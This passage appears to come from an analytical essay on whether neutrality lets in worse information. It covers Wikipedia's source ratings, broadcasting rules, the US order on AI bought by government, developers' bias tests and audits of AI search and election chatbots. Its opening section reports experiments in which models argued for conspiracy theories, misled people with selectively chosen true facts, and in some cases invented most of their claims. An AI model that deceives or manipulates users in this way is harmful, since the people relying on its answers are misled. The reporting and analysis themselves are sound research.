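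In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, about a third of its size in the first experiment, while the fall stayed at 11.0. This is close to equal-standard neutrality because both sides had to meet the same requirement, which made the side with the worse case much less persuasive.

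Part of the change came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought up facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the persuasive effect of the ordinary GPT-4o. Only 5.9% of its checkable claims for the theories were clearly false, so it mostly misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Checking each claim separately would miss most of this, as it would with the newspaper headlines about vaccine deaths.

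The fourth experiment allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When they were asked to argue for the theories, 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, as were 82.1% of Grok 4's and 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's, and all three models raised belief considerably. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. The difference suggests that accuracy depends on developers' choices, and later models may behave differently.

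Reassuringly, an immediate correction more than reversed the harm, and people's politics didn't reliably predict how easily the models swayed them. But the experiments weaken the hope that approval will keep AI answers honest. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against, and considered the two kinds of conversation about equally unbiased. Across all four experiments, in conversations where the models followed instructions, people rated models arguing against the theories somewhat higher, but this advantage didn't depend on how accurate the claims were.

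Stray and colleagues could reply that their rule relies on opponents, who have more reason than undecided people to object to a misleading argument. That is plausible, and repeating their study with factual questions and a few deliberately misleading answers could test it.

### Varying balance and source quality together

The argument that neutrality lets in worse information concerns both how much space each side gets and how good its sources are. There seems to be no experiment that varies both. Imundo and Rapp came closest when they varied the contrarian's expertise, but an expert can be wrong, and a person's credentials aren't the same as an outlet's record for accuracy.

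A suitable experiment could use a factual question with a known answer, such as how many ineligible ballots a state counted. Some participants would read a summary that gives both sides equal space, and others would read one that follows the evidence. Within each group, the weaker side's material would come from well-rated outlets for some participants and poorly rated outlets for others. If equal space misled people only when the sources were poor, an editor could keep it and choose better articles. If it misled them just as much when the sources were good, checking source quality wouldn't be enough. The finding that a contrarian's expertise made no difference points towards the second result, at least where the science is settled.

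## Rules for deciding how much room a view gets

Encyclopedias, broadcasters, governments and AI companies have had to choose their rules without such an experiment. Most of these rules depend on a word like "due", "reliable" or "legitimate". How much room a view with weak sources gets depends mainly on what that word means and who decides.

### Due weight on Wikipedia

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". They exclude unreliable sources, then give each view room according to its prominence in the reliable ones, which Wikipedians call due weight. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't affect how much room it gets.

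Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, suggested a practical test in 2003. It should be easy to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. The view of a tiny minority doesn't belong on Wikipedia "regardless of whether it is true", except perhaps in an article about that view. This makes Wikipedia slow by design, since someone who can prove an unpopular theory has to publish the proof elsewhere first.

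When good sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, editors describe both positions and aim for balance. They may not state a claim as fact if good sources seriously dispute it, or present it as mere opinion if no good source disputes it. This is equal-standard neutrality plus a rule about how much space each view gets, and the policy expressly rejects false balance.

The rule for dividing space matters a great deal once articles from poorly rated outlets are excluded. In the opening example, that leaves two of the twenty articles on postal voting from one side and eight from the other. If those ten were the only coverage and all counted equally, due weight would give the sides 20% and 80% of the space. The side with worse sources is disadvantaged twice, because its poor articles are excluded and its good ones then get less space because there are few of them.

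Whether this is fair depends on why they are few. If careful reporters looked for ineligible ballots and found hardly any, the claim that there are many deserves little room. But if one side has fewer careful outlets, their number doesn't show how good its arguments are. On a value question, such as how much risk of fraud is worth accepting, the number of good newspapers that share a view isn't evidence for it. The effect is milder in practice than in the example, since editors weigh the prominence of views rather than outlets, and a good newspaper may give a long account of a view it opposes.

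### The Daily Mail as a deprecated source

Since 2018 Wikipedia's editors have kept a list of ratings, from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", for sources they often argue about. They set the ratings in public, archived discussions. A rating can apply to a single subject, which is less crude than one score for everything an outlet publishes. In 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on most other subjects.

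In 2017, Wikipedia's editors deprecated their first source, the Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper. They cited its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", and confirmed the decision in 2019. Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources describes the effects of deprecation.

Suppose an editor wants to cite a Daily Mail article for the number of ineligible postal ballots. If the editor has no account, or one less than seven days old, a program will usually remove the link. A more established editor sees a warning and can cancel the edit or go ahead, though others may then delete the citation. The editor is supposed to look for the same figure in a better source. If no better source has it, the guidance allows that it may be valid to assume the figure is wrong. That assumption is safe only if better outlets have looked into the matter, as the calculations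 about unreported claims showed.

Editors may still cite the Daily Mail for its own opinions in an article about the newspaper, and some accept old issues as historical sources. Deprecating the newspaper also doesn't exclude its viewpoint. Editors can include an argument against postal voting if it appears in The Daily Telegraph, another right-leaning newspaper, which they rate as generally reliable.

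In a 2017 editorial, The Times attributed the decision less to a concern for accuracy than to "dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". Wales defended the decision by saying that the Mail ran stories that weren't true. Neither remark is much evidence. More interestingly, the politically balanced panel that Mosleh and colleagues used put the Daily Mail among the more trusted of its 60 sites. Many of the others were hoax or hyperpartisan sites, so the panel and the editors may both be right. A newspaper can be better than a hoax site and still not be good enough for an encyclopedia, so whether it counts as a low-quality source depends on where someone sets the cut-off.

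### Objections from Larry Sanger

The list's best-known critic is Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left it more than 20 years ago. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he argues that the list keeps out facts until mainstream outlets report them, citing the laboratory-leak hypothesis and the story of Hunter Biden's laptop. He adds that it shuts out conservative and religious opinion and drives conservative editors away. He proposes letting editors cite far more sources, naming the source of any controversial claim, and telling readers how different groups regard that source.

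Wikipedia's written rules let an editor cite a deprecated outlet for opinions if the article names the outlet. The same terms apply to Breitbart News on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left. The entry for Occupy Democrats in Wikipedia's list of perennial sources rules it out only as a reference for facts. But the exception allows little in practice. An opinion still needs some prominence in reliable sources before it gets any room, and Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources describes new references to such outlets as "extremely rare".

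Sanger also objects to making neutrality depend on reliability. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that settles this in advance has already taken a side. In his 2002 draft of the policy, he told editors to represent all sides fairly and never to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". On this view, anyone who complains of false balance is deciding which side is correct.

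This objection is strongest on religion and values. Sanger cites, for example, the article "Yahweh", which describes the God of the Bible as an ancient deity of weather and war and, he says, ignores religious scholars who disagree. On factual questions the objection goes too far. Sanger concedes that Wikipedia can't include every view because "there are many cranks in the world", so editors would still need some test for leaving views out. He complains that the current test disregards how common a view is in the general population. Popularity is a reasonable way to decide which disagreements readers should hear about, but it is poor evidence on factual questions such as how many ballots were ineligible.

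The laboratory-leak hypothesis shows what goes wrong under each approach. In June 2025 Wikipedia's article on the origin of the virus described leak explanations as "not supported by evidence". Some experts believe this, but the description gave readers little information about the gaps in the Chinese records. Sanger writes that many mainstream scientists think a leak is the most likely origin, but nearly all of the World Health Organization's panel favoured a spillover from animals.

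### Complaints from Congress, and Wikipedia's replies

In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained about the list in a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The Senate Commerce Committee published the full letter in *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. Cruz points out that editors rate CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. Editors give the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-wing group, a top rating, but have deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Cruz adds that every major language model has trained on Wikipedia, so any bias in it spreads.

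Fair raters would also produce these contrasts if the conservative outlets were worse, and the same is true of the average scores that conservatives cite against NewsGuard. Editors blacklisted links to the Heritage Foundation's site because of evidence that it planned to expose their identities, not because of its accuracy. They separately deprecated it for promoting disinformation.

But NewsGuard, another rater, disagrees with Wikipedia on some of the same outlets. NewsGuard says it scores Fox News above MSNBC, and the Daily Caller, a conservative site, above the liberal Daily Kos. Wikipedia's editors rank both pairs the other way round. For example, they have deprecated the Daily Caller but rate the Daily Kos only as generally unreliable. Two pairs that NewsGuard picked can't establish that Wikipedia has a general lean, but they show that careful raters can disagree about well-known outlets.

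The House Oversight Committee (2025) had written to the Foundation in August about a different problem, the suspected manipulation of articles by organised groups, citing reports on anti-Israel and pro-Kremlin editing. A fair source list would not protect against this, because a group can distort an article by choosing selectively among reliable sources.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Foundation, replied that much of Cruz's letter rested on misunderstandings of how Wikipedia works (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz doesn't seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*). The Foundation has also said that it doesn't intervene in how volunteers classify sources. That explains who is responsible for the ratings, but it doesn't address the complaint that the volunteers are biased. DiResta offers a better defence in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, arguing that the rules are public and anyone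 can take part.

In June 2026, Sanger proposed a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" and asked his roughly 90,000 followers on X to support it. Wikipedia prohibits canvassing, or recruiting outsiders to sway a decision, and the community banned Sanger for it on June 22 (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, *An exclusive club*, 2026). One editor told 404 Media that Sanger had only tried to start a conservative pressure group (*Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*). Sanger blames a small clique of anonymous administrators (*I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

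Without such a rule, whoever has the most followers could rewrite the source list. But if conservatives have already left in large numbers, as Sanger says, the rule also makes it hard for them to come back as a group. Research by the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson gives some support to Sanger's claim that they left, though the editors who left were more sympathetic to conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as well as to conservatism. Wikipedia could test its ratings without changing who edits, by having a politically balanced panel rate the disputed outlets' articles with the names removed and publishing any differences.

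### Broadcasting rules in Britain and the United States

British broadcasters must observe "due impartiality", which the regulator Ofcom enforces. Ofcom's code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters needn't divide time equally or include every argument, but on major political controversies they must include a wide range of significant views and give each due weight. Unlike Wikipedia, Ofcom has no list of approved sources. Broadcasters judge for themselves, and Ofcom considers complaints afterwards.

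In 2011 the BBC's governing body said that programmes may include a view that contradicts the scientific consensus, but must make clear how credible it is. The Today programme on BBC radio failed to do this in August 2017, when it interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister and a critic of climate policy. Lawson falsely claimed that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. Ofcom found in April 2018 that the BBC had broken the rules because the presenter hadn't sufficiently challenged Lawson's claims.

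A British broadcaster can air a badly supported view if somebody corrects it. This fits the finding by Schmid and colleagues that a rebuttal undid most of the damage from a denier's arguments. But a live presenter has to know the facts, and the regulator's ruling came eight months after listeners heard the claim.

Under the fairness doctrine, a looser rule that the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 1949 and abandoned in 1987, licensed stations in the United States had to cover controversial public issues and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The doctrine didn't require equal time, and it set no test for the quality of anyone's sources. Its opponents argued that stations avoided controversy altogether so they wouldn't have to air opposing views.

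Requiring broadcasters to air opposing views doesn't always let in worse information. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission applied the fairness doctrine to cigarette advertising, which meant stations had to carry a significant number of messages about the dangers of smoking. Tobacco companies had most of the airtime even though most of the evidence was against them, so making room for the other side improved what audiences heard. The general argument about neutrality leaves out cases where the side with worse information already has more room.

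### The US order on AI bought by government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

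In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. The guidance gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and required them to write the two principles into contracts. Vendors show compliance mainly by providing documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including bias test results. The guidance set no pass mark for neutrality. Stray and colleagues (2026) report that AI companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests, several of which the companies designed themselves.

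The two principles are compatible if ideological neutrality is a version of equal-standard neutrality. Suppose a civil servant asks a model whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. The truthful answer is that courts and audits found no fraud on a scale that would have changed the result, which supports one party's account against the other's. The order doesn't require equal room for both accounts, and reporting what the audits found is neither manipulation nor a partisan judgment.

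But someone has to decide what counts as an ideological dogma. The order's leading example is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the left. The order has no rule for which principle prevails when officials regard an accurate answer as ideological. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the principles may also have to pay for removing its system. A cautious company might therefore soften accurate answers that officials dislike, especially since it is unlikely to lose a contract for giving vague ones.

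The order also relies on the term "reliable information" without defining it. A developer might define it using outside source ratings, but the Federal Trade Commission has treated advertising companies' use of such ratings as possible collusion. The commission's orders don't cover AI developers, though they hardly encourage anyone to adopt a common standard.

### AI developers' rules and neutrality tests

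OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, come closest to Wikipedia's. On disputed topics, a model should describe the significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources, and give each attention according to how widely people accept it and how strong the evidence for it is. These two measures can conflict, for example when half the public believes a claim that the evidence contradicts. The claim would get half the room if only acceptance counted, but almost none if only evidence did.

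Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates the two kinds of question more clearly. Under it, Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The constitution also contains an explicit warning against false balance.

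Google says its Gemini app should reflect a range of views on subjective topics and on questions that authoritative sources can't easily settle, unless the user asks for a particular view. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted a model that can understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Its announcement included no similar rule about evidence.

xAI has published instructions that it gives to Grok. A version from July 2025 told the model to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims, and to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. This guards against relying on one side's newspapers. But it works on the sources' politics instead of their accuracy, so without some other check it could bring in poor outlets for the sake of range.

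Three of the companies have described tests of their own:

| Developer | What the test scores | Result the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | Five kinds of bias, such as one-sided coverage, in answers to about 500 questions | GPT-5 models about 30% less biased than earlier ones |
| Anthropic (November 2025) | Whether a model is equally helpful with opposed requests, in 1,350 pairs | Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94% |
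| Meta (April 2025) | Refusals on debated topics, and whether they fall unequally on the two sides | Refusals down from 7% with Llama 3.3 to under 2% with Llama 4 |

Anthropic also tested its competitors' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

None of the tests mainly measures factual accuracy, which the rules about evidence are meant to protect. In Anthropic's test, a model might have to write one essay on why the Republican approach to healthcare is better and another on why the Democratic approach is. The pair scores well if both essays are equally thorough and fluent, whether or not their facts are right. This is a sensible test of favouritism in a policy dispute. But if the evidence is weaker on one side, an honest model will write a more qualified essay for that side and could score worse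 than a model that fills the gap with poor sources. There is no sign that companies train models to do this, and testers could rule it out by checking the facts in both essays and reporting the errors beside the score for balance.

As a safeguard, OpenAI's test counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate perspectives exist, but the result then depends on somebody's view of what is legitimate. Stray and colleagues criticise all three companies for not defining terms such as "balance" and "bias" rigorously, for considering only a liberal–conservative divide in the United States, and for not asking people to judge the answers. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, which is too harsh on Anthropic, since it released its prompts and grading method.

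### The eight techniques of Fisher and colleagues

Fisher and colleagues don't propose a rule for weighing sources. Their eight techniques are ways of approximating neutrality in a single answer, in a whole system, or across all the AI systems that people use. The techniques differ considerably in what they do with weak sources:

| Technique | What happens | Effect on weak sources | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
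| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Keeps them out | Keeps good information out too |
| Avoidance | It offers a related fact instead of an answer | Mostly keeps them out | Frustrated users |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Depends on what counts as reasonable | Long answers, and false balance if the test is loose |
| Output transparency | It labels its answer as biased | Lets them in with a warning | Biased content may still persuade |
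| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and both sides alike | None | Less personal answers |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's politics | Lets more in for users whose side has worse sources | Reinforces users' existing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | None | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases | Lets them into some systems | Contradictory answers, and possibly more misinformation |

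Only refusal and avoidance reliably exclude weak sources, because neither answers the question. Fisher and colleagues warn that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and that a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a system. Avoidance can also favor a side. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the figure may look like a recommendation.

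Reasonable pluralism is the most useful of the eight techniques for someone who wants an answer. But Fisher and colleagues note that the philosopher John Rawls, whose idea they are using, deliberately left "reasonable" vague. If a viewpoint needs adequate evidence for its factual claims to count as reasonable, the technique becomes equal-standard neutrality. If having many sincere believers is enough, the technique also admits views based on weak sources.

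Uniform neutrality has a simple formal definition,

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

which means that the answer M to a question x should be about the same whether the user has characteristics K or L. A person in a conservative state and a person in a liberal one should get the same instructions for registering to vote. This helps accuracy, because the facts don't depend on who is asking. Fisher and colleagues also want a system to express similar sentiment about Trump and about Obama, and that is a different demand. If the two presidents' records differ on some point, equal sentiment could require shading the facts about one of them.

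For neutrality through diversity, the definition is that the answers of different systems to the same question vary by more than some amount k:

Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k.

This is harmless for a question about values. But when a question has one right answer, such as how many ineligible ballots a state counted, at least some of the systems must be wrong if they differ, so the technique needs to exclude settled factual questions. Stray and colleagues also prefer one source that everybody trusts to separate sources for hostile groups, though they accept that some AI systems may openly take a side.

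Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' freedom to choose. They don't compare them on accuracy, although they raise data quality as a reason to doubt that neutrality is desirable. A developer who chose a technique from this comparison alone could overlook the conflict between accuracy and neutrality.

The same gap affects how a system would pick a technique. One option they describe is a fixed decision tree, but they think it would work poorly for a question such as whether human activity causes climate change, because people could interpret the tree's questions differently. Much of that difficulty would go away if the tree's first question were whether the evidence settles the matter. The other option is to have users vote for their preferred answers, which they admit can favour the majority.

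When Fisher and colleagues tested current models, they wanted the models to give several viewpoints in reply to sincere questions about conspiracy theories and to refuse manipulative ones. That makes the treatment of a theory depend on how someone asks about it. But the theory is just as false either way, and the sincere person has a greater need for a clear account of the evidence.

### Combining a quality test with balance

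An editor or an AI assistant can keep some balance while admitting fewer weak sources than equal space alone would. One way is to apply the same quality test to every article, then give the sides equal room using only the articles that pass. In the earlier calculations, this was as accurate as using the test alone, but it left out some good articles from the side that had more of them.

This rule suits questions of value. On factual questions it can still produce false balance, so the editor should return to due weight after removing the weak articles.

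Another way is to find the best available source for each view, even if it takes longer for one side than for the other. An AI assistant might find a sound defence of postal voting in the first five search results but have to read fifty to find a sound case against it. Putting more effort into one side treats the two unequally, but it takes nothing away from readers and follows Mill's advice to hear a view from its best defender.

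The best available article on one side may still contain made-up figures, so the method needs a minimum standard. If no source meets it, the assistant reports that it found no good source for the claim. The summary could also be milder than what most people on that side believe, so the editor could ask some of them whether they recognise their view in it. Equal-approval neutrality already includes this check.

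When a weakly supported claim is too prominent to leave out, the editor can attribute it and add a label. Sanger and Gerken both recommend something like this, but Sanger's label would tell readers how various groups regard the source, while Gerken's would tell them how good the evidence is. Gerken's is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the claim is true. For example, using invented figures, an editor might write, "A campaign group alleges that the state counted 5,000 ineligible ballots, but it has not released its list, and the official audit found 40."

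Readers still see a claim that is printed with a correction, and some will remember only the claim. Koehler's experiments suggest that even exact figures beside the claim may not fully undo its effect. A label also takes up space, and it helps only readers who trust whoever wrote it. People also copy single sentences from an AI assistant's answer or ask for a shorter version, so the assistant should put the evidence in the same sentence as the claim, where it is harder to lose.

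## Audits of encyclopedias, search engines and AI assistants

Encyclopedias, search engines and most AI assistants list the pages they draw on, so outsiders can check which sources their rules allow. Auditors collect articles or answers in bulk, look up ratings for the cited sites, and compare the systems.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". The Grok model writes all the articles, and there were over a million of them by November.

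Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tested the claim to neutrality on 1,394 politicians from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023 and had an article in both encyclopedias. Four language models read every article and rated it from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). They rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased one way or the other, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Even Grok called Grokipedia's articles neutral less often than Wikipedia's:

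| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

To find out which politicians benefited, the researchers used experts' scores for each politician's party on nine scales, such as economic policy and support for LGBT equality. They then fitted the equation

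Wikipedia rating − Grokipedia rating = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₉x₉,

where each x is a party's score in standard deviations from the average. For right-wing economic policy, β is −0.226. So if one politician's party is a standard deviation further right than another's, Wikipedia's rating falls by 0.226 points relative to Grokipedia's. When the researchers analysed Grokipedia alone, the coefficient was 0.221, which leaves only about −0.005 for Wikipedia. Nearly all of the difference on economics therefore comes from Grokipedia favouring the right. On LGBT equality both encyclopedias leaned, Wikipedia towards supporters (0.077) and Grokipedia against them (−0.095).

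These effects are small on a five-point scale, and they depend on the four models used as judges. Nobody has checked the models' ratings against human readers'. Vlahos and colleagues cite several studies in which most leading models lean left, but they argue that Grok's agreement shows the pattern isn't caused by biased judges. That conclusion seems hasty, because Grok's ratings showed the smallest gap of the four and the evidence on Grok's own politics is mixed. They also based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, but when they repeated part of the test without the definition, 86% of the ratings were identical.

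This audit didn't examine citations. Vlahos and colleagues summarise earlier studies that did, including those by Triedman and Mantzarlis and by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, which found poorer citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Grokipedia used unreliable sources even more in articles on political and controversial subjects, which also differed most from Wikipedia's. All of this work used Grokipedia's first version. Its articles on the 1,394 politicians averaged about 15,500 words, compared with 6,500 in the next version, so the citations may have changed considerably too.

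Grokipedia therefore moved to the right of Wikipedia and used worse sources, as one would expect if neutrality lets in worse information. But xAI also replaced Wikipedia's volunteers and their list of source ratings with a language model, which could have lowered the quality of the citations by itself. The larger gap on political subjects doesn't show which change was responsible, since a source list probably helps most where poor sources are most common. A better test would have one model write the same articles twice, once with an instruction to give both sides equal space and once without, and then compare the ratings of the sources.

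### Search engines with and without AI

People accused search engines of favouring the left long before chatbots existed. In 2019 The Economist tested this claim on Google News by predicting each site's share of the results from its accuracy and the size of its audience. Left-leaning sites didn't do better than predicted. Some centre-left newspapers got a lot of links, but about as many as expected from their accuracy and readership.

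That is the right comparison if the accuracy scores are fair, but if they underrate conservative sites, a biased search engine could pass the test.

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison without this adjustment. They sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search tools (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode). The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first page of ordinary results listed an average of 10.3. Of all the sites found, 37% appeared only in the AI tools' answers.

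These extra sites didn't make the sources better overall. Bing had the highest average credibility score from Media Bias/Fact Check and Gemini the lowest, and four of the six AI tools fell between Bing and Google. But a few sites have a large effect on these averages. Wikipedia, which scores −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, supplied 41% of Gemini's rated citations. If Media Bias/Fact Check raised Wikipedia's score by five points, Gemini's average would rise by about two. Much of Bing's lead comes from its own site, bing.com, which has a high score and supplied 28% of its rated links.

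The sites cited by all eight services leaned left on average. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the political scores of the sites in each answer, and found that only 16% of Grok's answers averaged exactly zero, the lowest share of any AI tool. This is an odd way to measure neutrality, because an answer that cites one site at −6 and another at +6 gets a zero, while an answer that cites only a careful newspaper at −1 does not. In effect, it measures equal-space neutrality and doesn't account for the quality of the sources.

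Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only 9% of the sites in Bing's results and 29% of those in ChatGPT's, with the other services in between. About 63% of the queries were about entertainment, society or sport. The lean was therefore measured on a minority of the sites, mostly cited in answers to nonpolitical questions, and could be larger or smaller on political ones. The models also date from 2025.

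### How models choose between sources

An assistant that has found several pages must decide which to use. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the outlet's name affects this choice. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of news stories and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The stories in each pair differed only in the outlet's name, so any consistent preference had to come from the names. The larger models had strong and similar preferences.

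The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, which collects a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. The models had to choose one article per event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped between articles. Showing the names made the models choose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the names were swapped, models often chose right-leaning articles that carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning stories is therefore a preference for particular outlets.

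Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the lean stronger. Instructions worked better in another of the experiments, where models chose between sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Models may be better at applying a criterion than at ignoring a name. If so, developers who want models to rely less on reputation might do better to ask for the article with the best evidence, although Khan and colleagues didn't test this with news.

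Relying on an outlet's name can be reasonable, because the name is some evidence of the outlet's record. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the models' preferences are desirable. In their tests with research papers, models sensibly chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. But a model that relies on outlets' names has the same weakness as a filter based on outlet scores.

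Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed real reputations from the test by inventing the sources. They showed 13 models 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named).

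If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when no sources are named, and 62% when A comes from a government agency and the rival answer from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

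Repetition could reverse this order. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, with the claim shown twice | 34 points |
| One user, with the claim shown twice | 30 points |
| Two users, with the claim shown once | 6 points |

Adding a second user made little difference unless the text appeared again, and repeating one user's text had nearly as much effect as adding a second user's copy. A political side could therefore gain an advantage by having more sites that copy each other, even if a model favors neither side.

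Warning the models about repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so a current assistant that can compare its sources before replying may do better.

### Sources cited when models check political claims

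In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check over 6,000 politicians' claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated, and looked at what models cited. Two versions of GPT-4o with web search cited at least one page in 59–72% of answers, depending on the version and setup, and linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 44–59% of answers.

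The sites these two models cited tended to have high NewsGuard scores and lean left. Both patterns remained when the researchers left out PolitiFact and when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with another set of quality ratings.

"Left-leaning" describes these sites' audiences. The scale runs from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for sites that only Republicans shared. If Republicans trust an accurate, even-handed outlet less than Democrats do, as they do mainstream outlets in general, they will probably share it less too, and it will count as left-leaning. An assistant that chose sources purely for accuracy could therefore have a left-leaning source list even if neither the assistant nor its sources favoured the left. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search tools or the information available.

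Better sources helped the models a great deal. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with PolitiFact's six possible verdicts, ordinary models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on their own. The best scored 0.90 when they were given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. However, each summary included the verdict, so a model only had to find the right summary and repeat its verdict. This is good evidence that models can use a reliable source they are given, but it doesn't show that they can identify one themselves.

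### Chatbots in the 2026 US elections

Several groups audited AI chatbots before the elections of November 3, 2026. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, asked five AI models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days and collected more than 15,750 answers. Two models that answered the same question on the same day usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

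The models also used different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government sites, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news outlets, and it almost never cited campaign or government sites. The most-cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and The New York Times for Grok.

A campaign site is a good source for what a candidate promises, even though it is highly partisan. An assistant can easily represent both sides by citing both candidates' sites, provided that it attributes the promises and checks each site's claims about the opponent's record elsewhere.

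The politics of a model's sources may not match the politics of its answers. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) tracked four chatbots' answers about six Senate races over two months. The chatbots agreed on health care but differed on prices, and Grok leaned Republican. Yet the news outlet that Grok cited most in Miyazaki and Thompson's audit was The New York Times, which conservatives often accuse of a liberal bias. The two audits asked different questions, so the contrast may not hold for the same set of answers. But a model can take facts from a newspaper that one side prefers and still select or present them in a way that suits the other side.

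NewsGuard examined 168 answers from seven chatbots and found that 81 of them (48.2%) cited at least one partisan website posing as a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who wrote in Politico Magazine that chatbots were serving voters partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

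NewsGuard sells source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but anyone can verify the count by checking whether each cited site belongs to a political network. The choice of questions matters more, because if NewsGuard asked mainly about races that these networks cover heavily, 48.2% would be too high for election questions in general.

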